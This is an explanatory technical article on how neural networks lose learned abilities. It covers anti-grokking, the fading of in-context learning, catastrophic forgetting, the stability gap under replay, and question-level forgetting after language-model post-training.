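On the digits, with weight decay set to 0.01, test accuracy declined slightly from its peak and then stayed nearly level for a long time. Without weight decay, the overall size of the weights kept growing and test accuracy collapsed. The theory of competing circuits relies on weight decay, so it doesn't predict this collapse. Prakash and Martin don't list the weight decay they used for modular addition, so it's hard to say whether the cause is the same there.

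### Signals in the weights

Prakash and Martin looked for signs of the collapse with WeightWatcher, a tool Martin created that needs only the model's weights, not its training or test data. A layer's weights form a grid of numbers, from which the tool calculates eigenvalues. These measure how strongly the layer responds to particular patterns in its input. In a grid of random numbers, the eigenvalues stay within a predictable range, and training usually pushes some of them beyond it.

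The tool finds correlation traps by shuffling the numbers in the grid. Shuffling destroys the learned patterns, so the eigenvalues should return to the random range. A correlation trap is an eigenvalue that stays far above that range. A single very large weight can cause one, because shuffling moves the weight but doesn't make it smaller. After the collapse, the first layer of the digit network had a weight of about −14.8, well outside its earlier range.

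The digit network had no traps before grokking or at peak accuracy. By the end it had an average of 7.5 in the first layer and one in the second. The modular addition network went from none to an average of about five per layer. But the version of the digit network with weight decay also developed traps, two in the first layer and one in the second, although its accuracy barely fell. So a trap alone doesn't show that a network has lost much of its ability.

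The exponent alpha describes the large eigenvalues before any shuffling. Their density falls roughly as

density at λ ∝ λ^(−α)

Eigenvalues of a given size are 16 times as common as eigenvalues twice that size if alpha is 4, but only 4 times as common if alpha is 2. A low alpha therefore means the layer has relatively many very strong patterns. According to the theory behind the tool, an alpha near 2 is ideal, a value above 5 or 6 indicates the layer has learned little, and a value below 2 indicates overfitting, where the layer fits its training examples too closely.

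On the digits, average alpha fell from 4.0 before grokking to 2.9 at peak accuracy and 1.1 after the collapse. On modular addition, it fell from 4.1 to 2.0 at peak accuracy but rose to 3.9 after the collapse. That is close to its value before grokking, so alpha alone could not distinguish those two states, although traps could.

It is also unclear whether alpha changes early enough to serve as a warning. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (Prakash and Martin, 2025) describes alpha's drop below 2 as both preceding and coinciding with the fall in accuracy on the digits. The later paper places the drop just after the fall in one passage and calls it an early warning in another. Other measures, including the total size of the weights and the share of inactive neurons, didn't clearly identify the collapse.

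In the modular addition network, the same six frequencies, which form three mirror-image pairs, were the most prominent in the stored numbers throughout. They made up about 28% of the signal before grokking, 89% at its peak and 12% after the fall. Even after the fall, the right answer still had the highest score when the researchers averaged the output over all questions. Part of the rule seems to have remained while other signals increasingly obscured it, like the cleanup stage in reverse.

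### Was the loss as fast as the gain?

In the main digit experiment, most of the rise occurred between steps 100,000 and 1,000,000 (9% of the run), and the fall between steps 1,000,000 and 10,000,000 (90%). Both look equally steep on Prakash and Martin's logarithmic axis. Either change could have taken only part of its interval, but these figures give no reason to call the loss abrupt, and they suggest that it was slower than the gain.

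The speeds of gain and loss are harder to compare for ungrokking. In one of Varma and colleagues' grokking runs, test loss began to fall at step 3,500 and the network generalised well by step 6,000, so the gain took about 2,500 steps. For the additional tasks, they trained grokked networks on the smaller dataset for 100,000 steps and reported the accuracy at the end. The loss of accuracy therefore took at most 100,000 steps, but it could have been faster or slower than the gain.

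A rounding error can cause a much faster loss of ability. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, trained a network without weight decay to calculate the remainder when a² + b² is divided by 97. Test accuracy reached 61%, then dropped to 23% in a single spike near step 1,250. With a corrected formula for the loss function, accuracy kept rising to 85%.

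The error occurs when a network becomes very confident. Calculating the loss involves adding a tiny number to 1, and in the common 32-bit format the result rounds to exactly 1 once the right answer's logit is about 16.6 above the others combined. The gradient for the right answer then becomes zero, while the gradients for the wrong answers don't. Adam, which rescales the gradients, adapts to these very small values, so it takes far too large a step when the missing gradient returns. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, found that the step at such a spike was typically about 50 times as large as the one before, and that calculating the loss in 64-bit format removed the spikes.

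Rounding can't explain the collapse on the digits, because Prakash and Martin used 64-bit numbers and a different loss formula. It could have contributed to the collapse on modular addition, for which they don't list the number format or the loss formula. A researcher who sees a sudden late collapse should rule out rounding before looking for a deeper cause.

### From small tasks to large models

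Both grokking and its loss are more likely in these experiments than in the training of large language models, because these networks keep training for a very long time after they fit their training data perfectly. The digit network processed 200 images per step, so over ten million steps it saw each of its 1,000 images about two million times. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that test performance in large-scale training usually follows training performance closely, without the long delay typical of grokking.

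The tasks are also unusually simple. Modular addition has one compact rule, and Varma and colleagues say their explanation depends on a clear gap between memorising and generalising circuits. A language model needs many circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, which probably differ widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. If there are many partial solutions between memorising and a general rule, the model can move through them gradually. Varma and colleagues expect the ideas of circuits and efficiency to carry over, but note that efficiency is harder to define when no circuit fits the training data perfectly.

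Fine-tuning on a small dataset is a closer parallel to ungrokking, since it also removes most of the examples that supported earlier abilities. But fine-tuning usually introduces new data, and a large model has many abilities that could change at once. The experiments show that a network can lose a rule without training on anything that contradicts it, but not how much data a language model needs to keep one.

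Evidence of anti-grokking in large models is weaker still. Prakash and Martin found an unusually large number of layers with alpha below 2 in two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and suggest that this could harm performance. They don't show that either model lost an ability during training. Alpha rose during the collapse on modular addition but fell during the collapse on digits, so a low value in a finished model is a reason to test it further but doesn't show that it has forgotten anything.

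## In-context learning: sudden arrival and later fading

Language models trained on ordinary text suddenly learn to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. This is a simple form of in-context learning, which means using examples in the prompt to solve a task without changing the weights. In small transformers trained for long enough, in-context learning can fade while the training loss is still falling.

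### How a network copies

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates the lists layer by layer. Attention is the step that moves information from one token to another, and each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel. For the current token, a head computes a query q, which encodes what would be relevant. For that token and every earlier one, it computes a key k, which encodes what the token offers, and a value v, which holds the information to pass on. Comparing the query with the keys gives a set of weights that add up to 1:

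weight on token j = e^(q·k_j) / sum over all tokens i of e^(q·k_i)

The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. The weights together form the head's attention pattern.

Copying takes two heads in different layers, as Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat. The cat". A previous-token head in an earlier layer puts its weight on the token just before each position, which adds a record of that token:

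| Position | Token | Record added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | none |
| 2 | cat | follows "The" |
| 3 | sat | follows "cat" |
| 4 | . | follows "sat" |
| 5 | The | follows "." |
| 6 | cat | follows "The" |

At position 6, the query of the induction head in the later layer matches the record "follows 'cat'", so the head puts its attention weight on position 3 and makes "sat" more likely as the next token. The same procedure works for any repeated sequence, whatever the tokens are. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads using random tokens repeated in the same order, which no model could have memorised.

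### The jump early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th, which shows how much the model gains from the extra context. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from below 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, which was perhaps 1–2% of training for the large models. Loss is a continuous measure, so an all-or-nothing scoring rule can't explain the jump.

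The change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the overall training loss. It improved some predictions but made others worse. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" after earlier mentions of the name. But they became worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appeared, because "Mrs" had come before "Dursley" earlier in the text.

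The formation of induction heads could coincide with the arrival of in-context learning without causing it. Olsson and colleagues found that removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. Barez and colleagues point out that removing a head from a finished model shows that the head matters at that checkpoint, but doesn't show that its formation produced the ability. Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it, which is the function of a previous-token head. One-layer models, which otherwise develop little in-context learning, then acquired it, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

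The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for each large model and did not test the effect of removing heads. Some other change in the same period, such as the model learning to combine layers, could have produced both the induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning.

The jump also doesn't bring every ability that people call in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights on tasks demonstrated by ten examples in the prompt. In the larger models, accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads, whose output carries a compact summary of the task. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads while keeping function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Function-vector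 heads appear later in training, and many start out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore speculate that copying may help a model learn the more abstract mechanism.

### Different seeds, different times

Baherwani and colleagues asked when particular abilities appear in the Pythia models. They used five sizes, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, and ten random seeds for each size. Every run had 154 checkpoints. They tested four tasks:

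- copying the last token of a repeated string, such as the 9 in a second run of the digits 1 to 9
- completing a word that has already appeared, such as "tion" after "atten"
- continuing a numbered list
- naming the recipient in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to"

The researchers counted a model as having the ability if its most likely next token was correct at the final checkpoint. They then searched by bisection for the first checkpoint that gave the right answer, to avoid testing all 154.

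The same ability appeared at very different points in runs that differed only in their seed. Some of the smaller models never learned to copy the string, but all ten models did at 160 million weights, as did all ten at 410 million. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Even small models learned word completion early, but most models of around 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2 model, still couldn't name the recipient.

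Most of these results come from a single prompt per task. When the researchers tried several prompts for the copying task, the jumps came at different training steps. But the prompts partly shared a mechanism. In the 410-million-weight models, the sets of the 16 most important heads for two prompts overlapped nearly five times as much as random sets would.

### Transplanting attention patterns

To find out what had changed at the jump, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that gave the right answer with the one just before it, usually 1,000 steps earlier. Their patching test works as follows:

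1. Run the later checkpoint on the prompt and record the attention pattern of every head.
2. Run the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, but replace one head's pattern with the recorded one. The values, and everything else in the network, stay as they were.
3. Measure how much the probability of the right answer rises, and repeat this for every head.
4. Take the 16 heads with the largest effect and replace all their patterns at once.

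The researchers first excluded heads whose main change was to put more weight on the first token of the prompt, which is common among attention heads but was hard to interpret here. Inserting the other top heads' attention patterns into the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the later one's performance. Replacing more heads raised the probability further. In the copying example, the model needed both a previous-token head and a head that attends to the token to copy.

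This is causal evidence that the earlier checkpoint could already turn a good attention pattern into the right answer but didn't yet attend to the right tokens. But the transplanted patterns help a good deal, since a copying head's pattern points straight at the token to copy. No ordinary prompt could supply that, so the test doesn't show that a user could have elicited the ability at the earlier checkpoint. The transplant also makes the ability appear only one checkpoint earlier.

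Baherwani and colleagues studied why these patterns take so long to appear and then form quickly, using artificial tasks for which they knew the right pattern. In one task, a one-layer transformer was given 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each of which depended on three of the original bits. The loss stayed flat for long stretches, then dropped each time the network learned the right three positions for another output bit. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores at the right positions, the network learned the task almost immediately. In a harder version with eight relevant bits per output, ordinary training made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while training with the bonus finished in under 1,000.

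Longer inputs made the search harder, even when the rule stayed the same. Similarly, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a longer context slows the formation of induction heads. Adding heads helped in the artificial tasks, perhaps because each head searches separately, and this may be why larger models learn the patterns sooner. The Pythia experiments cover only elementary tasks and models with fewer than a billion weights, so it's still unclear whether more complex abilities also emerge only after an attention pattern forms.

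### Training past the usual stopping point

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, examined whether in-context learning lasts. They trained a 12-layer transformer on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence had eight labelled images, followed by a ninth whose label the network had to predict. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a matching image and copy its label. But each of the 1,600 characters kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorise the labels in its weights.

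The test for in-context learning made memorised labels useless by randomly assigning the labels 0 and 1 to two characters. It showed the model four images of each character, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

Earlier researchers used the same settings but stopped training at 500,000 steps, before performance on this test peaked, so they saw no decline. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. In-context learning rose to a peak, then faded gradually as the network relied more on memory. Accuracy on the training sequences was 100% and training loss kept falling, so a developer who watched only those two measures would have had no reason to suspect the decline.

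The fading was slower than the gain. The clearest figures come from a smaller version of the experiment in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025). In-context learning was present by about 3 million training sequences and had been replaced by about 20 million. At 32 sequences per step, the replacement took roughly 530,000 steps, over five times as long as all the training before it. Frequent testing would easily have caught such a decline if it included a test for in-context learning.

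In the 2023 experiments, several conditions changed how long the ability lasted:

- More characters to memorise gave a higher peak and a slower decline. Making some characters much more common than others, as words are in natural language, delayed both the peak and the decline, though extreme imbalance prevented in-context learning altogether.
- Deeper networks lost the ability at about the same rate. Wider ones lost it more slowly.
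- A penalty on large weights, similar to weight decay, stopped the fading for as long as the researchers trained, and memorisation declined instead. Too strong a penalty brought the fading back.

Singh and colleagues describe the fading as the opposite of grokking, because the network moves from a more general solution to a less general one. The weight penalty's effect fits the idea of circuit efficiency from grokking research. Copying from context seems to need smaller weights than memorising thousands of labels, so the penalty favours copying.

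### Shared parts and competition

Singh and colleagues (2025) investigated why in-context learning appears at all if memory eventually replaces it. They used a transformer with two attention layers, trained on images of 12,800 characters. Each sequence contained two labelled images and a third to classify.

The strategy that replaced in-context learning combined memorisation with use of the prompt. The network had memorised which label belongs to which character, but could use these pairings only if the right label appeared somewhere in the prompt. When it did, even next to the wrong image, accuracy reached 98.7%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two labels. Without the right label in the prompt, the network did barely better than chance.

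Both strategies use the second layer to copy a label from the prompt to the output, but they differ in the first layer. For in-context learning, first-layer heads attach each label to the image just before it, so the second layer can find the label next to a matching image. For the hybrid strategy, the same heads attend to the label itself, and the second layer selects the label that training linked to the character.

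To check this, the researchers took checkpoints from throughout training and replaced the second layer of each with the one from the end of the run. For checkpoints after the initial jump, this made little difference to behaviour. When they instead fixed the first layer at a given checkpoint, the balance between the strategies stopped changing. The induction heads were therefore still in place after in-context learning had faded, but they now supported a different strategy.

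The shared second layer also helps in-context learning to appear. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network got stuck for a long time. It learned quickly once the researchers gave it the second layer from the finished hybrid network. They call this mixture of help and rivalry "coopetition", and summarise it in a small mathematical model:

loss = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α × C

Here E₁ is the error of in-context learning and E₂ is the error of the hybrid strategy. The two strategies share most of their parts, but the hybrid's separate part is larger and therefore slower to learn, so in-context learning improves first. C is a penalty for having both separate parts at once, and α sets its strength. Even when E₁ reaches zero, a loss of μ × E₂ remains, so training continues to improve the hybrid. Once E₂ is close to zero, E₁ hardly affects the loss, and the penalty makes in-context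 learning fade.

The constant μ represents a lasting disadvantage of in-context learning. It probably arises because the matching image in the prompt is a different drawing of the same character, so the match is never exact. The model predicts that in-context learning will persist if this disadvantage is removed. When the researchers tested this by using the same drawing twice, in-context learning persisted in the small network and in the larger one from 2023. This successful prediction makes the account more convincing than one fitted only to the original curves.

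### From simple to accurate

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, found a similar change in a different task. Each prompt contained points generated by a linear rule with eight unknown coefficients plus noise, and a two-layer transformer had to predict the next value. The training data used a fixed set of M rules, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768, or in one case an unlimited number of rules.

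One solution is ridge regression, a standard method that estimates the coefficients from the points in the prompt and works for any rule. Another is to memorise the M training rules and average them, giving most weight to those that fit the points best. This second solution is more accurate than ridge regression on the training rules but less accurate on new ones. For intermediate values of M, the network first moved towards ridge regression and then towards the memorised rules, and its error on new rules fell and later rose.

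Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity that shifts during training. The Bayesian theory they use ranks solutions by approximately

n × loss + λ × ln n

where n is the amount of data and λ measures a solution's complexity. The lowest total wins. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the general solution has a loss of 0.20 and a λ of 50, and the specialised one has a loss of 0.19 and a λ of 150. The general solution wins up to about 117,000 examples. Beyond that, the small difference in loss outweighs the difference in complexity, because n grows much faster than ln n. The researchers' estimates of complexity in their transformers support this explanation. But the theory concerns ideal Bayesian inference, and ordinary training follows it only by analogy, so it can't give the step at which a network will switch.

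A theory by Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, adds the role of rare items. Memory is unreliable for an item the network has seen only a few times. With C possible labels and N examples of the item, the extra loss from relying on a good memory-based estimate is roughly

(C − 1)/2 × ln N / N

With ten labels, that is about 0.21 after 100 examples and 0.03 after 1,000. Copying from the prompt works from the start, but irrelevant examples in the prompt cause some error that more training can't remove. Memory therefore overtakes copying sooner for common items than for rare ones. This fits what Singh and colleagues found, which is that in-context learning faded more slowly when there were more characters and each appeared less often.

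### Has this happened in models trained on natural text?

*Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of narrower losses in checkpoints of BERT models, which learn by filling in missing words. The researchers used a probe to tell nouns from adjectives in sentences of the form "The dog is happy". They replaced the noun and adjective with random lists of numbers that the model had never seen, so only a word's position could reveal its type. The probe's accuracy rose early in BERT's training and fell to chance by the end. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights showed the same rise and fall.

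With real words, the advantage of using context declined more slowly, and it declined sooner for common words than for rare ones. By the end, the models increasingly treated "happy" as an adjective even in "The happy is dog". This is a real change in how they process text, but a probe for word types covers only a small part of in-context learning, and users rarely enter words a model has never seen.

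Anand and colleagues trained a network on a small artificial version of the task and, every 1,000 steps, erased what it had stored about individual words. The network then kept its ability to handle unseen words, which supports the view that memorised information displaces the use of context. A penalty on large weights, which had protected in-context learning in the Omniglot experiments, didn't protect this ability.

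*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) mainly studies how to predict the arrival of induction, but it also reports a partial loss of induction in Pythia-70M. The induction score measures how strongly a head attends to the right token in a repeated random sequence. The model's highest score rose from near zero to 0.93 between 1.07 and about 2.1 billion tokens, but had fallen to 0.36 by 67 billion. These figures don't show whether the fall was abrupt, because it happened somewhere in a span of about 65 billion tokens.

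Howe counts this as a regression in capability, but the score measures attention heads, not the model's answers. Yin and Steinhardt found that heads can lose induction score as they turn into function-vector heads. If that happened here, the model may have replaced a simple mechanism with a better one. Baherwani and colleagues tested ten models of this size and report that once a model found the right answer to one of their prompts, it didn't go back to wrong ones. The fall in Pythia-70M's score is weak evidence that the model lost the ability to copy, but it is a reason to test copying directly at later checkpoints.

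None of these studies shows a large language model losing its general ability to learn in context during pretraining. In the models that Olsson and colleagues followed, the benefit of a longer context stayed constant after the early jump, although other mechanisms could have replaced induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that removing induction heads from fully trained models still reduced their ability to learn from examples in the prompt, especially in models that gain layers during training or use the same layers repeatedly.

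Natural text also contains a huge number of different items, most of them rare, and these properties delayed fading in the experiments. Singh and colleagues suggest that this may explain why nobody had documented fading in large language models, but warn that the risk grows as developers train small models on ever more data. Fine-tuning can remove this protection by repeating a small set of items many times. When Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, to memorise certain data, its ability to learn from the prompt declined.

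## How fast capabilities are lost when the training data change

Anti-grokking and the fading of in-context learning can both happen while a network keeps training on the same data. Networks more commonly lose capabilities when the data change, as when a developer trains a network on one task and then on another. Catastrophic forgetting can take as few as ten updates if the new data include no examples of the old task. Even when those examples are kept, performance on the old task may collapse briefly.

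### How an update for one task damages another

Each update moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on the current batch, whatever that does to other examples. For a small step,

change in old loss ≈ −learning rate × (old gradient · new gradient)

The product of the two gradients is positive if the same change in the weights would improve both tasks, and negative if it would improve one and worsen the other. But once a network has finished learning the old task, it is near a minimum of that task's loss, where the gradient is close to zero, so the formula predicts almost no damage. The damage comes from the curvature of the old loss, which rises as the weights move away from the minimum.

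An invented network with just two weights, x and y, shows how this plays out:

old loss = (x − y)²

new loss = 10 × (x − 1)²

The old task requires the two weights to be equal, and the new task requires one of them, x, to be 1. Suppose training on the old task has left both weights at 0. Setting both to 1 would solve both tasks, so the network has enough capacity for both.

When the model trains only on the new task with a learning rate of 0.025, each step halves the distance between x and 1. The other weight stays at 0 because the new loss doesn't depend on it. The old loss rises to 0.25, 0.56, 0.77 and 0.88 in the first four steps, then approaches 1 more slowly. Most of the increase comes early because the new loss and its gradient are largest just after the switch.

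### A steep start and a long tail

De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, measured how fast image classifiers forget by testing them after every update. One of their benchmarks, Split-MNIST, divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each, which the network learns one after another. Without any protection for old tasks, accuracy on a task fell by an average of 86 percentage points within ten updates, or about 2% of the roughly 500 updates spent training on each pair of digits.

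The loss was less sudden on Split-MiniImagenet, which divides 100 kinds of object into 20 tasks. The steepest fall averaged 28 points within ten updates and 53 points within 100 updates. The 53-point fall was nearly the largest possible.

Davidson and Mozer (2019), in *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, looked at the whole curve. They taught a network ten yes/no questions about pictures of coloured shapes, such as whether a picture contained a red object. Whenever the network had mastered all the questions so far, they made a copy, trained the copy on the next question only, and tracked its accuracy on the old ones. Guessing gets half of such questions right, so they defined the strength of a memory, m, by

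accuracy = 0.5 + 0.5 × m

and fitted two formulas to its decline:

exponential: m = α × e^(−βt)

power law: m = α × (1 + γt)^(−β)

Here t is the number of batches of new training, α is the initial strength, β controls the speed and γ sets the time scale. Under exponential decay, a memory loses the same share of its remaining strength in every batch. Under a power law, the share lost per batch keeps shrinking, so traces of the memory last much longer. If both curves reach half strength after ten batches, and β is 1 for the power law, then after 100 batches 0.1% of the initial strength remains under exponential decay and 9% under the power law.

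Davidson and Mozer fitted each formula to the first half of the data and used it to predict the second half:

| Formula | Mean squared error, first half | Mean squared error, second half |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.0198 | 0.0192 |
| Power law | 0.0045 | 0.0232 |

The power law has an extra adjustable number, which helps it fit the first half. The exponential predicted the second half slightly better and was the better fit in 24 of 45 cases. Davidson and Mozer then used the exponential, but their data don't clearly favor it. Both formulas describe a decline that is steepest at the start.

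The same steep start appears with a measure other than accuracy. Sanati and colleagues measure forgetting by how inconsistent an update makes a learner's predictions with its earlier ones. In a small network that learned one class of points after another, this measure also rose sharply when training switched classes.

In Davidson and Mozer's experiment, the network also forgot a question more slowly the more often it had been retrained on it. Learning the second question severely disrupted the first, but nothing comparable happened with later questions. Experiments with only two tasks, which are common in research on forgetting, may therefore exaggerate how much networks forget.

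A network can forget even if the new examples are of the same kind as the old ones. In *Chunking*, Lee and Storkey (2023) split photographs from 100 categories into 50 chunks with the same mix of categories, and trained a network on one chunk at a time. The network reached 100% accuracy on each chunk, but once training moved to the next chunk, its accuracy on the previous one quickly fell to about the same level as its accuracy on photographs it had never seen. Its accuracy on unseen photographs improved from chunk to chunk, so the network was keeping general knowledge while losing its memory of particular pictures.

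Lee and Storkey compared three ways of training on the same photographs. A network that had access to all of them throughout reached 74% accuracy. One that received them in ten successive chunks, each with the same mix of categories, reached 63%, and one that received ten new categories at a time reached 53%. About half of the shortfall came from losing access to earlier examples, and the rest from the change in categories. The second network's training resembles ungrokking because examples disappear without anything contradicting them.

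### The stability gap

A common protection against forgetting is experience replay, in which the developer stores some old examples in a buffer and mixes them into the training batches for the new task. In experiments by De Lange and colleagues, each update used as many stored examples as new ones, and the buffers held between 1,000 and 10,000 images.

When researchers trained a network on one task after another, they had usually tested it only at the end of each task. De Lange and colleagues tested after every update and saw accuracy on old tasks drop sharply as each new task began, then recover at least partly before that task ended. They named this drop and recovery the stability gap.

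The two ways of testing can give very different results. In a version of Split-MNIST in which the network saw each new image only once, tests at the ends of tasks showed about 5 points of forgetting, but the steepest fall within ten updates was nearly 40 points.

To capture the worst moment, De Lange and colleagues defined minimum accuracy. For each earlier task, take the lowest accuracy in any test since the network finished learning it, then average over those tasks:

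minimum accuracy = (1 / number of earlier tasks) × sum over earlier tasks of the lowest accuracy since learning

The gap between minimum accuracy and average accuracy at the end of training widens as tasks become less alike. In one experiment, the network learned to read digits at three successive angles. Minimum accuracy was 94.3% when the angles were 10 degrees apart and 69.2% when they were 80 degrees apart, a drop of 25 points. Average accuracy at the end of training dropped by only 6.6 points.

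On some benchmarks, accuracy on old tasks dropped to zero. That is worse than guessing, so the network must have been systematically labelling old pictures as new categories. This bias can deepen the stability gap, but the gap also occurs without it. It appeared with the rotated digits, where the labels never change, and on Mini-DomainNet, where the network learns the same 126 categories from clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches in turn.

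### Why replay doesn't prevent the drop

De Lange and colleagues attribute the gap to the near-zero gradient on old examples when a new task begins. The network already does well on the stored examples, so the first updates come almost entirely from the new ones. The stored examples start to counteract these updates only after the weights have moved and the loss on the old task has risen, so replay works partly by teaching the old task again.

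The two-weight network behaves this way if training minimises the sum of both losses, which corresponds to replaying all old data. The old loss jumps from 0 to 0.25 in the first step, peaks at 0.60 in the fourth, and falls to a tenth of that peak by about step 30. The total loss decreases at every step, so someone who monitored only the total would see steady improvement.

A larger buffer doesn't remove the problem. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, trained a network on all the data from every task so far and still saw severe temporary drops in performance on the first task. They conclude that the path the weights take during training matters, as well as their final values. In the two-weight example, raising x and y together would keep the old loss at zero throughout. Hess and colleagues cite evidence that such harmless paths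 often exist in real networks too, but standard training misses them because it follows the steepest descent of the total loss.

Gradient projection removes the part of an update that would raise the loss on old examples. Hess and colleagues combined it with replay in a series of preregistered experiments and found no clear and consistent benefit.

Other protective methods penalise changes to important weights or to the network's outputs. At the first update of a new task, nothing has changed yet, so the penalty has no effect. De Lange and colleagues found a stability gap with three such methods, even when each task had its own set of outputs.

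### What changes with the interval between tests

De Lange and colleagues also varied how often they tested networks trained with replay. The table gives minimum accuracy in per cent, averaged over five seeds:

| Updates between tests | Split-MNIST | Split-CIFAR10 | Split-MiniImagenet | Mini-DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 77.4 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 11.0 |
| 100 | 91.3 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 15.8 |
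| 1,000 | 91.3 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 16.5 |

De Lange and colleagues put the Split-MiniImagenet results in the main text as evidence that frequent testing is crucial. Average accuracy at the end of training was 32.9%, while the minimum was 0.5% with the most frequent tests and 3.6% with the rarest. But testing a thousand times as often lowered the measured minimum by only three points, and any of the four schedules would have revealed that accuracy on old tasks had been close to zero at some point.

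Some of that difference arises because tests after every update include the tests after every tenth one, so on the same run they can't produce a higher minimum. Subtracting the minimum from the final average of 32.9% doesn't give the size of the recovery, because that average covers all 20 tasks at one moment and includes the task the network has just learned. The minimum also doesn't show how long accuracy stayed low, since one bad update can produce the same value as a hundred.

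The Split-MNIST results support frequent testing more strongly. A developer who tested every 100 updates would report a minimum accuracy of 91.3% and conclude that the old tasks were safe throughout, when accuracy had dropped to 73.0%. On Split-CIFAR10, which uses photographs of animals and vehicles, detection depended partly on luck. In two of the five runs, tests every 100 updates completely missed a fall to zero accuracy on the fourth task. How much testing at a given interval misses therefore depends on how long the drop lasts, which varies between benchmarks.

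### The same gap in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards for its own actions, so its training data change whenever its behaviour does. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a stability gap also occurs in this setting. Their networks had to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. The three tasks had the same physics and rewards, and differed only in how they rotated or mirrored the four numbers that described the state of the cart and pole to the network.

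The researchers used four standard algorithms: DQN and SAC-D, which choose between pushing left and right, and DDPG and SAC, which choose how hard to push. When a new task began, the networks kept practising all earlier ones, with each batch split equally among the tasks. The researchers tested each network every 15 simulation steps for the first 30,000 steps of a task and every 250 steps after that. Each test averaged 15 attempts, and each algorithm ran with 50 seeds.

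With all four algorithms, performance on an earlier task dropped sharply after at least one switch and then recovered partly or completely. The pattern remained when Pusch and colleagues left out the best and worst quarters of the runs, so a few failed runs can't account for it. It also remained when they stopped clearing the stored experience and the optimiser's internal state at each switch, a reset that might itself have disrupted performance. They plot the drops but don't state their sizes.

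They also tested networks along the straight line between the weights at the end of one task and the weights at the end of the next. With SAC and SAC-D, these networks performed the first task about as well, on average, as the networks at either end, so a path that avoided the drop in performance existed, but training followed a different one. With DQN and DDPG, performance also dropped along the straight line, so a path that avoids the drop would have to be curved, if one exists.

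The tasks are very simple, and in practice a change of task would usually alter the goal or the physics too. But the result shows that the gap can also occur in a type of training that developers now use on language models.

### Language models: lost answers behind a rising average

Developers usually compare a language model's average scores before and after each stage of training. An average can hide a lot of forgetting, because

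new accuracy = old accuracy + share of questions gained − share of questions lost

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared answers question by question. They tested almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 public benchmarks. One was a Llama model with 8 billion weights that had received further training on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1. After a correction for guessing, the shares of questions it lost and gained were:

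| Category | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.3% | 35.0% |
| Logic | 4.8% | 28.9% |
| Liberal arts | 9.4% | 10.3% |
| Culture | 29.0% | 2.8% |
| All questions | 9.3% | 15.4% |

The model improved overall but lost more than a quarter of the answers in one category, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed the loss.

Some of these changes are noise. Harmon and colleagues sampled answers at random from the model's probabilities, and on multiple-choice questions a model can get an answer right by luck the first time and wrong the next. They estimate the share of questions that seem forgotten for this reason as

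(1 − old accuracy) / (number of options − 1) × (1 − new accuracy)

and subtract it. This removes only part of the noise. Take a model that knows 60% of the answers to four-option questions and guesses the rest, and test it twice with no training in between. It scores about 70% both times, and 7.5% of its answers change from right to wrong. The formula gives 0.3/3 × 0.3, or 3%, so the other 4.5% would count as forgotten. The estimate is too low because it assumes that an error in the second test is equally likely on every question, when it is much likelier on the ones the model has to guess.

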